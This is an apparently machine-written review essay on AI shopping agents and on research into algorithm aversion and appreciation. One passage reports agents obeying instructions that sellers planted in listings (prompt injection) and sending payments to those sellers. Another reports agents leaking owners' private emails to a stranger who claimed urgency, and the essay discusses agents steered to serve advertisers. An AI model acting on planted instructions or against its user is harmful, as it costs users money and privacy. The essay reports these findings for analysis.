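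In the same experiment, by contrast with Wu and colleagues', a "Sponsored" tag made the models less likely to choose a product. They picked a product 7.9% to 8.9% of the time, depending on the model, when they would otherwise have picked it 10% of the time. Language models therefore don't seem to have a built-in bias toward advertisers, although the two experiments used different models and tasks. Their behavior depends a lot on whether the person giving the instructions wants to serve the shopper or sell to her.

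Bansal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Some models came close to the best possible result for their customers when given the three best matches for a request, but did worse when they had more search results to sort through. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

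Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes, not to misaligned incentives. Haste may explain some of the losses. Every model tested favoured the first offer it received, and took it between 60% and 100% of the time. Taking the first of several equally good offers doesn't hurt the customer, but an agent that doesn't wait will also miss a better offer that arrives second.

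Sellers can exploit these weaknesses. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. This raised the product's market share by an average of three to six percentage points, depending on the buying model, and by more than 20 points in a few cases. In Bansal and colleagues' market, some businesses claimed fake awards or invented reviews, and others planted text that looked like an instruction to the customer's agent (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tactics, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that had planted the instruction. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) finds that planted wording in a worse option can make a model pass over the best one.

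One way to tell whether an agent has been steered or is making a mistake is to change who pays. If its choices change with the payments, somebody has steered it, whereas an agent that keeps picking the top row regardless of which seller is there is making a mistake. But *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) explains how others can profit from such a mistake. A platform that auctions its best positions will put the highest bidders where agents tend to look, and will earn more because of the agents' bias, even if it doesn't know about the bias or intend to exploit it. The shopper then pays for a steered choice, although an investigator would find nothing wrong with her agent's instructions.

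### What users suspect and what they choose

Many people suspect that AI shopping agents serve someone other than the shopper. In March 2026, Horizon Media, the largest American media agency, surveyed 1,000 US consumers who use AI. *More than Half of Consumers Distrust AI Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that 76% think these agents should work for them, and 27% think they do. VML, a WPP marketing agency, surveyed 28,000 people in 17 countries, and Scripps News reports that more than half worry about commercial influence on AI shopping tools.

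PayPal and Commerce, which sells software to online shops, surveyed 3,000 shoppers in Britain, the United States and Australia. FashionUnited's *More than half of consumers interested in using Agentic AI tools* reports that 55% say sponsored content must be clearly identifiable, and 46% say brands should not be allowed to pay for preferential treatment.

PSE Consulting, a payments consultancy, asked 4,250 people in Britain, the United States, France and Germany which AI assistant they would choose. The Paypers reports that 43% preferred a free one with recommendations influenced by advertising, while only 27% would pay for an impartial one. Americans were the most willing to pay, at 34%. Of all respondents, 40% said that advertising would reduce their trust in an AI's recommendations, and older people were more likely to say so than younger ones.

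All of these organisations do business with companies that sell to consumers, which is a reason to treat their figures with some caution. Horizon Media, for example, claims that brands risk losing the loyalty of 27% of their customers. It got this number by multiplying the 68% who think an agent may not act in their interests by the 40% who expect to feel anxious or frustrated even after a successful purchase. But people who expect to feel anxious won't necessarily abandon a brand. The surveys also asked different people different questions, so nobody knows how many of those who distrust agents would still choose the free one.

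It can be rational to use a free assistant despite suspecting it of bias. Suppose an impartial assistant costs $10 a month, or $120 a year. If the free one steers its user into overpaying by $3 on each of 30 purchases a year, she loses $90 but saves $120. She also can't easily verify that the paid assistant is impartial, even after using it, so she is right to hesitate before paying extra for it.

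A free, advertising-funded assistant can be a sensible choice for advice but a poor one for making purchases. If she lets it book flights, a single $580 booking when a $300 flight was available would cost her more than she saves in two years by not paying for a subscription. If she asks only for a recommendation, she can catch this by quickly comparing prices, and 58% of the people in VML's survey said they cross-check what an AI recommends.

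The users in these surveys seem much warier than the European investors, most of whom believed their financial advisers were independent. But people can be suspicious in general and still miss a biased recommendation, and Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that few people can spot one.

### A legal duty of loyalty

The law has long addressed this problem for human agents, such as lawyers and brokers, by imposing a duty of loyalty to the client. Cheong, Hua and colleagues summarise the American rules in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. An agent must act solely for the principal and may not take secret profits or undisclosed commissions. An agent who serves several principals needs the informed consent of all of them. An agent who breaks these rules may have to hand over any gains and pay for the harm.

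A duty of loyalty for software would go further than consumer protection law. Wu and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission already treats presenting a ranking as objective when payment determines it as potentially deceptive. A company can generally avoid that problem by disclosing the payment. A duty of loyalty would also govern what the agent does with the traveller's money. Because a breach can require the agent to surrender its profit, the traveller could have a remedy even where it is hard to prove which flight she would otherwise have taken.

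In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) analyses AI agents using agency law and the economics of principal-agent problems, and counts loyalty among the main difficulties. He doubts that the usual solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human agent could match. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities more visible and to settle who is liable for them.

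Enforcement is the weak point. Suppose a company earns $20 each time its agent steers a booking, and users detect one case in a hundred. If the company only has to return the $20 when caught, it loses an average of 20 cents per steered booking, so steering remains very profitable. The penalty would have to exceed $2,000 per detected case to remove the incentive. Software does make enforcement easier in one way, because a human adviser's bias has to be proved client by client, while a single sentence in a system prompt could expose the company to claims over every booking the prompt affected.

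Cheong and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that an AI agent answers to too many parties. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the product, the providers of the tools it uses, and the user. The user has no contract with most of the others and can't see or change what they have done. Any of them could build in a preference that conflicts with the user's.

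*Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tool providers whose servers deliver advertising to agents through the tools the agents call. Website publishers also have a stake, because they lose advertising revenue when an agent reads a page and the user never sees it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) discusses a rule that would require agents to show users a publisher's ads in return for access to its pages. Such a rule would give agents a legal obligation to someone other than their users.

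Strangers can also take control of agents. Cheong and colleagues describe a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent. Nobody had paid for these agents to act against their owners. The agents lacked a reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow, which a duty of loyalty doesn't provide.

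The objection is strong against treating the software itself as the legal agent, since a program has no assets or reputation to lose, but weaker against putting the duty on a company. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that human agents also work through organisations and subagents, and that the law handles this by treating each link as a separate principal-agent relationship. Lawmakers could make the company that offers the agent liable to the user for the whole product, and let it recover its losses from its suppliers. This would give the company a reason to check which models and tools it uses. The law would still have to address consent, because if users can waive the duty by accepting the terms of service, most probably will.

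### User-paid agents, labels and audits

A subscription helps keep a developer loyal to users only if nobody else pays the developer. A company can charge a subscription and also collect a fee from merchants, so "ad-free" is a weaker promise than "we take no money from sellers". A subscription also doesn't prevent errors such as favouring options in the top row. People who don't pay for an agent still get the steered version, and they were the majority in PSE Consulting's survey.

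Labels are cheaper and more popular, but Salvi and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence that they work. A warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share of people who chose sponsored books from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The label told people which books were sponsored, but not that the chatbot's comparison of the books was itself the advertisement. Companies also have a reason to keep labels inconspicuous. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing advertising for a product that users had asked about made the AI seem less neutral and reduced their trust in it, though that loss of trust may be entirely warranted.

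An AI agent that shops for a user reads the product labels on the user's behalf. In Allouah and colleagues' test shop, the models were only modestly less likely to choose a product if it was marked as sponsored, but an "Overall Pick" badge from the platform raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%. A rule that covered ads but not badges would leave the stronger influence unregulated, much as India's disclosure rule left insurance agents free to move customers to policies it didn't cover.

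Salvi and colleagues suggest separating the part of the system that makes recommendations from the company's commercial aims, and having outsiders audit system prompts and models' behaviour. An auditor can request the same flight thousands of times while changing which airline is the sponsor, which no user can do. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials per setting, which leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points when the true rate is near 50%. Running about 2,400 trials, still a small number for software, would narrow the margin to two points.

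The auditor has to test the product that customers use, though, and a company can change that product overnight. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to the top one. An audit of the preview would have been wrong about the release, even though Google had no apparent intention of steering anyone. A company that did want to steer customers could remove the instruction before a scheduled audit and restore it afterwards. Auditors would therefore need to run unannounced tests through ordinary customer accounts and have access to records of past system prompts.

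## How people react to an algorithm's mistakes

When a software agent books the wrong flight, the traveller may judge it more harshly than she would judge a person who made the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a commuter who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Very few people would stop trusting their own judgment after that, but if a navigation app had suggested the detour, many would be reluctant to follow its advice again.

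### How seeing a model's errors changes people's bets

In each of the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*, participants had to bet on forecasts from either a statistical model or a human. In three studies, the task was to predict how well business-school students had done. In the other two, participants used facts such as a US state's population rank and number of major airports to predict where it ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers.

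| Study | Participants | Forecasts | Human alternative | Average bonus from the model | Average bonus from the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students | The participant | $1.78 | $1.38 |
| 2 | 206 | Students | The participant | $1.77 | $1.09 |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | The participant | $0.48 | $0.31 |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | The participant | $0.49 | $0.30 |
| 4 | 354 | Students | Another participant | $1.79 | $1.38 |

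Most participants went through an unpaid practice round before they bet. Some made forecasts and learned how far off they were, some saw the model's forecasts and the true results, and some did both. A control group skipped the round. In Study 4, participants saw another person's forecasts instead of making their own. In Study 2, everyone saw both sets of forecasts, and the researchers varied how they paid for accuracy.

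The model was more accurate than people in every study. Human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's when the forecasts were about students, and 90% to 97% more when they were about airline passengers.

Study 3b was the largest. *Reproducing the original findings*, a chapter of a teaching text, recalculates its results from the raw data and arrives at the published figures:

| What participants saw before betting | Bet on the model | Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | Confidence in themselves (1 to 5) |
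|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54% | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own forecasts | 60% | 3.61 | 2.78 |
| The model's forecasts | 44% | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 42% | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Overall, 57% of those who had not seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. Whether people had seen their own forecasts made no significant difference, although those forecasts were about twice as far off as the model's. The other three studies that compared groups had similar results. Across all five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it.

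Confidence followed the same pattern. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less confident in it in all four studies. Seeing the human's forecasts significantly reduced confidence in the human only in Study 4, where the human was someone other than the participant.

Lost confidence can't explain every refusal, though. In Study 3b, people who saw both sets of forecasts were still more confident in the model than in themselves, but 58% bet on themselves. Among people who had never seen the model's forecasts, 43% also refused it. If 43% of the first group would have refused it anyway, seeing its errors caused only about a quarter of that group's refusals. Some people may simply want to make their own forecasts.

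### Whether the finding holds up

The evidence is weakest in Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 3a. Participants who had seen the model win bet on it less often than those who had not seen its forecasts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .111, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 11% of the time). It was significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4. The researchers also report weaker results in similar studies before Study 3a, which is why they repeated Study 3a with a larger sample. The effect is probably real, but it may be smaller than it looked in Study 1.

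According to *Replication report resources*, another chapter of the same teaching text, the only published replication is by Jung and Seiter, who repeated Study 3b in 2021 and found an effect of similar size, about 14 percentage points.

Experiments with other designs have had more mixed results. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know, and their reliance differed only when the advisers were familiar and made errors. This supports the original account, in which people turn against algorithms after seeing them fail. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about the source. Participants did not systematically favour answers from humans.

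Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) observe in *Algorithm appreciation* that the business press had taken up a broader version of this idea, that people distrust algorithms in general. Customers are more likely to reject a booking agent after its first visible mistake than at first sight, but a manager who has read only the broader version might expect them to reject it from the start.

In one experiment, people did not abandon an algorithm faster than an expert, even after a serious mistake. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, asked 87 people in Britain to forecast river levels for a flood-protection organisation. Participants made an estimate, saw a forecast from either an "algorithm" or an "expert", and could then revise their estimate. Both advisers gave the same numbers. In the first of ten rounds, the advice was so bad that following it cost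 participants 30% of their starting money. Over the later rounds, use of the algorithm's advice grew more than use of the expert's.

The experiment had only about 44 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. But its design resembles how people use software more closely than a single bet does, and it suggests why the effect might fade. Each forecast came with the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so participants could see that one terrible forecast was unusual. People who have just watched a booking go wrong rarely see such a figure.

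Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, measured how severely people judged a human and an algorithm that had made exactly the same mistakes, which none of the experiments above did. In their first study, 594 people read about a test of college admissions in which either an admissions officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 applicants who would fail to graduate. Some participants read that human officers were the conventional choice, and others that algorithms were. In both versions, the conventional choice had been in place for ten years, 85% of the industry used it, and the college's system depended on it.

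When humans conventionally did the job, people rated the algorithm's mistakes at 5.0 on a six-point scale of severity and concern, and a human officer's identical mistakes at 4.2. When algorithms conventionally did it, the ratings were 4.9 and 4.6. The gap shrank by more than half, from about 0.8 points to 0.3. Participants across the two studies could even be biased against the human when they recommended which of the two to use in future.

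Much of the harshness towards machines may therefore be due to their being new, and it could fade as booking agents become common. Judging new systems more harshly may also be reasonable rather than biased. A system that most of an industry has used for a decade has probably worked tolerably well, so a reader has some reason to treat its failure in one test as bad luck. The participants also had no money at stake, unlike those who bet on forecasts.

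### Four explanations

Disappointment doesn't fully explain why people turn against an algorithm after it makes mistakes. A common explanation is that they expect machines to be perfect, so any error shocks them. The control group in Study 3b did expect far too much of the model, predicting that it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right when it managed only 6. But they also expected to get 17 right themselves, and people managed about 2. After seeing both sets of forecasts, participants lowered their estimates to 16 for the model and 9 for themselves. Disappointment alone should have turned them against their own forecasts too.

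Two further findings count against this explanation. In Study 3a, people who had seen the model's forecasts said on average that it had done about as well as they expected. In Study 3b, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Even so, high expectations may well contribute to people's distrust of the model.

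Another explanation is that people become less sensitive to additional error as errors grow. Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti found this pattern, which they call diminishing sensitivity to error, in a series of experiments described by Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works. People see a larger difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 than between forecasts that are off by 10 and by 12.

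A less accurate forecaster can be more attractive if each additional unit of error feels less bad than the last. Suppose that how bad an error feels grows with its square root, so an error of 4 feels twice as bad as an error of 1. A model that is always off by 4 then has an average badness of 2. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5, but an average badness of only about 1.6. Dietvorst and Bharti's participants preferred forecasters with a better chance of being perfect, even if they also made more large errors. Participants were also willing to pay more for such a model when its expected earnings were no higher. As a task became less predictable, they became more likely to rely on themselves, although the algorithm was using the best possible strategy.

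The same habit could make the traveller trust a dangerous agent too much. Suppose one agent overpays by $25 on each of 50 trips, which costs her $1,250. Another books 49 trips perfectly and wastes $1,600 on the last. Under the square-root rule, the first agent gets a badness score of 250 and the second only 40, so she would prefer the second even though it costs her $350 more. Diminishing sensitivity therefore predicts that people will distrust agents too little when their failures are rare and severe.

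Diminishing sensitivity also can't easily explain the bets in Study 3b. According to Dietvorst and Bharti, people favour their own forecasts because they think these are more likely to be perfect. But in every group in Study 3b, people thought the model was more likely to make a perfect forecast and expected it to have a smaller average error. Anyone who believes both should choose the model, however they weigh small errors against large ones. Diminishing sensitivity may matter more in tasks where people think they could be exactly right.

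People may also believe that humans learn from mistakes and machines don't. Participants in the 2015 studies rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes. Showing that an algorithm's performance had improved over time made people trust it more and choose it more often when the choice had real consequences. Even giving it a name that implied learning helped. Similarly, in the *Watch Me Improve* experiment, the difference between human and algorithmic advisers disappeared after the advisers demonstrated that they could learn.

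Of the four explanations, this one has the most direct experimental support, and the belief behind it is sometimes right. The model in the 2015 studies was a fixed formula that would never learn from a bad forecast. But learning could hardly have helped the participants either, because they got no feedback during the ten paid forecasts in Study 1 and made only one in the airline studies. Practice doesn't seem to have helped them much. In Study 1, people's average error was 26.7 percentiles in the practice round and 26.6 in the paid round, although the paid figure includes people who had not practised.

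Users of a booking agent need to know whether the agent or its developer learns from a mistake. Telling the agent about a wrong date may change how it behaves for the rest of the conversation, but a lasting correction may require the agent to store the instruction or the developer to change the product. A human travel agent will usually remember an angry client, but only a developer can correct the mistake for every customer at once.

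People may also judge one machine by the failure of another. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found that people generalised a government AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalised a human official's failure to other officials. They attribute this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are. This can be a mistake, as when someone who reads about a faulty benefits formula refuses to use a navigation app. But many companies build their agents on the same few language models, so two agents with different names may share a weakness. A traveller who sees one fail has reason to be wary of the other if the fault is in the shared model, but not if it is in the first company's payment page.

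### When a larger loss of confidence is justified

Software often fails consistently, which gives users a good reason to react more strongly to its errors than to a person's. A program that misreads a date may do so every time the same circumstances arise, whereas a person who misreads one because he is tired may read the next correctly.

Suppose the traveller's agent books the wrong date for a flight that leaves just after midnight. This could be a random slip, which it makes on 2% of all trips, or a fault that causes it to get every such flight wrong. If she previously thought there was a 10% chance that it had this fault, she should now put the chance at

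0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 85%.

She would have less reason to suspect a lasting fault if a human travel agent made the same mistake. Suppose she had thought there was a 1% chance that he always gets such flights wrong. By the same calculation, his mistake raises that chance to about 34%, and he will probably be more careful after she complains. She is therefore right to lose much more confidence in the software than in the human agent.

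But this applies only to flights around midnight. The agent's chance of getting a noon flight wrong is still 2%, so the suspected fault gives her no reason to stop using it for those. She can also test her suspicion easily by asking it to prepare another midnight booking and checking the date before she pays. One correct booking would rule out a fault that occurs every time, but a language model's answers can vary between attempts, so she might want to try it several times.

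Agents built on language models seem to make both kinds of error. Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents prefer certain positions on the page, which is a recurring fault. The agents also sometimes fail to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products, which may be closer to a slip. A fault can change when the developer updates the model, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's did, so a user who stopped using an agent last year because of one error may be avoiding a fault that no longer exists.

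This defence does not justify the choice of participants who saw the model forecast better than they did and still bet against it. The researchers drew the practice and paid forecasts at random from the same pool of students or states, so a recurring fault in the model, such as misjudging small states, would tend to show up about as often in practice as in the paid forecasts. The model's average error already included the errors caused by such faults, and it was still lower than the participant's.

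In Study 3b, people who had seen both sets of forecasts underestimated the model's advantage more than the control group did, despite having better evidence. The true difference in average error was about 4 ranks. The control group guessed that the model would be off by 5.1 ranks on average and that they themselves would be off by 8.1, a difference of 3.0. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts guessed 6.5 and 8.3, a difference of 1.8. They gave these estimates after betting, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choice. But on average they still thought the model was better, so betting on themselves was hard to defend even by their own estimates. Doing so cost them about 20 cents, or 40% of what the model would have earned.

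Participants are harder to fault in the student forecasts. The control group in Study 1 thought the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time and that they would do so 37% of the time. Those who saw both sets of forecasts gave estimates of 37% and 32%. The true figures were about 18% and 14%, so the group that saw the forecasts came closer to the model's real advantage of about four percentage points, estimating it at five points rather than ten. Fifteen practice forecasts were also too few to separate skill from luck reliably, and about a third of those who saw both sets in Study 1 didn't see the model outperform them. They were right to become less impressed by the model, but it was still the better choice, because their whole bonus depended on one set of forecasts and the model's were slightly more accurate.

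The traveller has more reason for caution than the participants did. Her next trip may be unlike the earlier ones, and she can't tell from a good record on direct flights within Europe how the agent will handle a connection through Tokyo. A participant could lose at most a few dollars by trusting the model, while a bad booking could cost her hundreds. In the participants' case, no one stood to gain from the model misleading them. After a mistake, she can reasonably refuse to delegate an unfamiliar or expensive trip. But refusing to let the agent book the route it has handled well 30 times is much closer to what the participants did.

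People can react only to errors they see, so they may prefer a worse agent whose errors are hidden. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they can't see. The most severe failures of AI agents may also be the hardest to notice, as participants in Mittal and colleagues' study thought. An agent that admits it booked the wrong date may therefore lose customers to one that overpays for every ticket without anyone noticing. If users react only to mistakes they see, developers have a reason to hide mistakes, and users then have less information for deciding when to delegate.

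### Whether explaining a model makes people use it

Showing people how a model works might help them put its mistakes in perspective. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested this with 280 people who predicted how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour. Participants could earn up to £5 for accuracy. They all learned that the model was off by 80 bicycles on average, when average demand was 190. About half also saw graphs of how the model used each fact, such as the temperature or the time of day.

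The researchers asked 180 of the participants to choose between using the model and relying on themselves. Some 63.9% of those who had seen the graphs chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .724). Letting people adjust the model's predictions had a much larger effect.

This result is too imprecise to show that transparency doesn't work. With so few people, it is compatible with anything from an 11-point fall in use to an 18-point rise, which would be enough to offset the effect of seeing the model err in Study 3b. Participants who saw the graphs also made predictions that were about 7 bicycles more accurate on average, but Bohlen and colleagues calculate that the study would have needed 1,289 people to detect such a small effect reliably.

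The experiment also tested a limited kind of transparency. Participants saw the graphs once, before they knew they would have to choose, and nobody checked whether they had studied them. They read about the model's average error but did not watch it make a bad prediction before choosing. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an explanation can restore people's confidence just after they have seen a mistake.

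In earlier research cited by Bohlen and colleagues, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people were not necessarily more likely to follow a simple model they could inspect than a complex one they couldn't.

Explanations do seem to make people say they trust automated decisions more. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, describes a 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues of a study on public trust in such decisions. The replication confirmed that explaining the algorithm increases trust. The atlas records the outcome as mixed because making the algorithm accessible also mattered, which it had not in the original study. Higher trust ratings do not necessarily lead people to use an algorithm more.

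Dietvorst and colleagues also suggest that people may be less willing to use a transparent algorithm if they can see that it will err. This reluctance would do no harm if it helped them avoid using the algorithm in cases it handles badly. After the midnight booking, for example, the traveller would learn little from a general account of how the agent chooses flights. She would know which other bookings to check if a log showed that the agent had converted the departure time to the wrong time zone.

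## When people prefer a machine's judgement and when they reject it

In Dietvorst and colleagues' largest experiment, most people who had not yet seen the model make a mistake bet on it rather than on themselves. Logg and colleagues found that people often give the same advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, an effect the researchers call algorithm appreciation.

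### How far advice moves people

Logg and colleagues asked people for an estimate, gave them advice, and then let them revise. Their measure, weight on advice, is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, then could revise their guess after receiving advice. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. On average, people moved 30% of the way from their first guess to the advice when the label credited other participants, and 45% when it credited an algorithm. This percentage is called the weight on advice. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 149 at 30% and to 152 at 45%. The effect size d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by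 their standard deviation, was 0.42. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Both labels were true, because the advice was an average of 415 people's guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm. Logg and colleagues got similar results when people forecast songs' positions in the charts and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. When Logg and colleagues asked researchers in the field to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers predicted the opposite.

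Moving 45% of the way towards the advice was still too little. People should usually move about halfway when their adviser is as accurate as they are, and this advice was an average of 415 guesses, which is normally much more accurate than a single guess. But people tend to move only 30% to 35% of the way towards advice from another person. Labelling the advice as an algorithm's therefore reduced people's general tendency to give advice too little weight.

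The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's. National security professionals who make forecasts for a living also relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which hurt their accuracy. Someone who has booked her own flights for twenty years is experienced and would be comparing a software agent's judgement with her own, so she may be especially hard to persuade.

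### Tasks that seem to call for a person

People trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, or dependent on taste or feeling, than for tasks that seem objective. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann reported this in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), based on four online experiments with over 1,400 people and two online field studies with over 56,000. In a later summary, Castelo and colleagues explain that people think machines are capable of logic but not emotion or intuition, and so expect them to do badly at tasks where humans rely on those.

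Describing a task differently can make it seem more objective. Boston University's research summary *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* describes two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One just mentioned the advice, while the other claimed that studies show objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose a partner. More people clicked on the second. This finding could help companies sell such a service, but it doesn't show that the algorithm was good at matchmaking.

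In Logg and colleagues' experiment, people preferred an algorithm's advice on predicting romantic attraction, even though the task is highly subjective. Castelo and colleagues have suggested that Logg and colleagues studied decisions made for other people, whereas most work on algorithm aversion concerns decisions people make for themselves. That description fits the matchmaking task but hardly fits the photograph task. Who gives the human advice may also matter. In earlier research that Logg and colleagues cite, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a recommender system's. Friends know a person's tastes, an advantage over an algorithm that the 48 strangers who supplied the human advice on attraction did not have.

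People also resist machines in medicine, even though it looks more objective, since a mole either is cancerous or isn't. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge traced this resistance to what they call uniqueness neglect, a worry that a machine will treat patients as average cases and miss what is different about them. The resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human doctor.

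Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) objected to how others read this work. People preferred a human provider when the human and the AI had equally good records, but clearly preferred the AI once they knew it performed better. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. Resistance is one consideration people weigh against others, such as cost and accuracy. Suppose a patient values having a human doctor as much as five percentage points of accuracy. She will choose a doctor who is right 90% of the time over an AI that is right 92% of the time, but she will choose the AI if it is right 97% of the time.

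Whether giving up those five points of accuracy is a mistake depends on the patient. Someone with a rare condition may be right to fear that a system trained on common cases will misjudge hers. But most patients can't be unusual, so a patient who would give up accuracy because she feels unique is probably making a mistake.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people resist medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand, and partly because they think they understand how doctors decide when they don't. A patient who rejects the machine because its reasoning is opaque may understand the doctor's reasoning no better.

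People resist machines making moral decisions for different reasons. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (discussed below) cite research by Bigman and Gray in which people objected to machines making these decisions because they saw the machines as "mindless". Dietvorst and Bartels found that people also expect an algorithm to decide by adding up the consequences, and that many object to deciding some questions that way. Greater accuracy would not answer either objection. If a person thinks that only someone capable of guilt should decide who gets parole, that objection does not rest on a mistake about the machine's error rate.

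People may drop this objection when a machine is convenient, though. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments published mainly since 2020, describes two experiments by Hüholt and Szech in which people's choices affected real donations. Participants delegated these moral choices to an AI more often than to another human, apparently because it let them shift responsibility. In another experiment described there, by Feier and colleagues, people who had delegated a task were treated more leniently after a bad result if a machine had done the work, while delegating to another human brought no comparable leniency. So a high rate of delegation, like a low one, can be a poor guide to trust.

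The traveller's request for the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon on Friday is objective, and the answer would be the same for anyone. Choosing a hotel for her parents' anniversary is a matter of taste, and she may reasonably doubt that the program knows what her father complains about.

### What three meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. Three meta-analyses from 2025 compare how people respond to AI and to humans doing the same job. In all three, the effect size, d, is positive when people favoured the AI and negative when they favoured the human.

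In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people's preference depends on whether they think the AI is more capable than a human and whether they think the task needs a personal approach. People favoured the AI when it seemed more capable and a personal approach seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27). In all other cases, they favoured the human (d = −0.50).

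According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people favour AI for forecasting a product's sales. They are reluctant to use it for recommending films or diagnosing skin cancer, even though it does at least as well as people, because these tasks seem personal. The same task can seem personal to some people but not to others. A recruiter may regard ranking CVs as routine work for a machine, while the applicants feel that a person ought to read theirs.

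In a supplement to their paper, Qin and colleagues give separate results for the four combinations after removing eight outliers, which makes some of the negative figures milder:

| AI more capable? | Personal approach needed? | Number of effect sizes | Average d | Range expected for 80% of similar studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 106 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
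| No | Yes | 181 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | 92 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Two-thirds of the effect sizes are in the last two rows, which cover tasks for which AI did not seem more capable than people. Choosing the human for those tasks may be sensible. The second row is the most relevant to why people distrust machines that outperform them, because it covers cases where people rejected a machine that seemed better, but it includes only 27 effect sizes.

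Another result in the supplement counts against the idea that people simply want machines for logic and humans for feeling. Qin and colleagues had coders rate how analytical and how emotional each task was, then used these ratings as predictors in place of, or alongside, capability and personalisation. None of the combinations significantly predicted when people would favour AI. This does not refute Castelo and colleagues, because an analytical task is not quite the same as an objective one, but it suggests that people's beliefs about the machine's skill matter more than how analytical or emotional the task is.

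Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found an average aversion to AI of d = −0.21. The aversion was stronger in transport and public safety than in business and management. It has shrunk over two decades of experiments and is close to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgements of competence and performance.

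Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found a small average preference for humans over AI (−0.15) across 287 effect sizes and 119,358 participants. With a difference of that size, if one randomly chosen person rated an AI and another rated a human doing the same work, the AI would get the higher rating about 46% of the time. Individual results varied widely, from −2.04 to 1.53, and a quarter of them were above 0.26.

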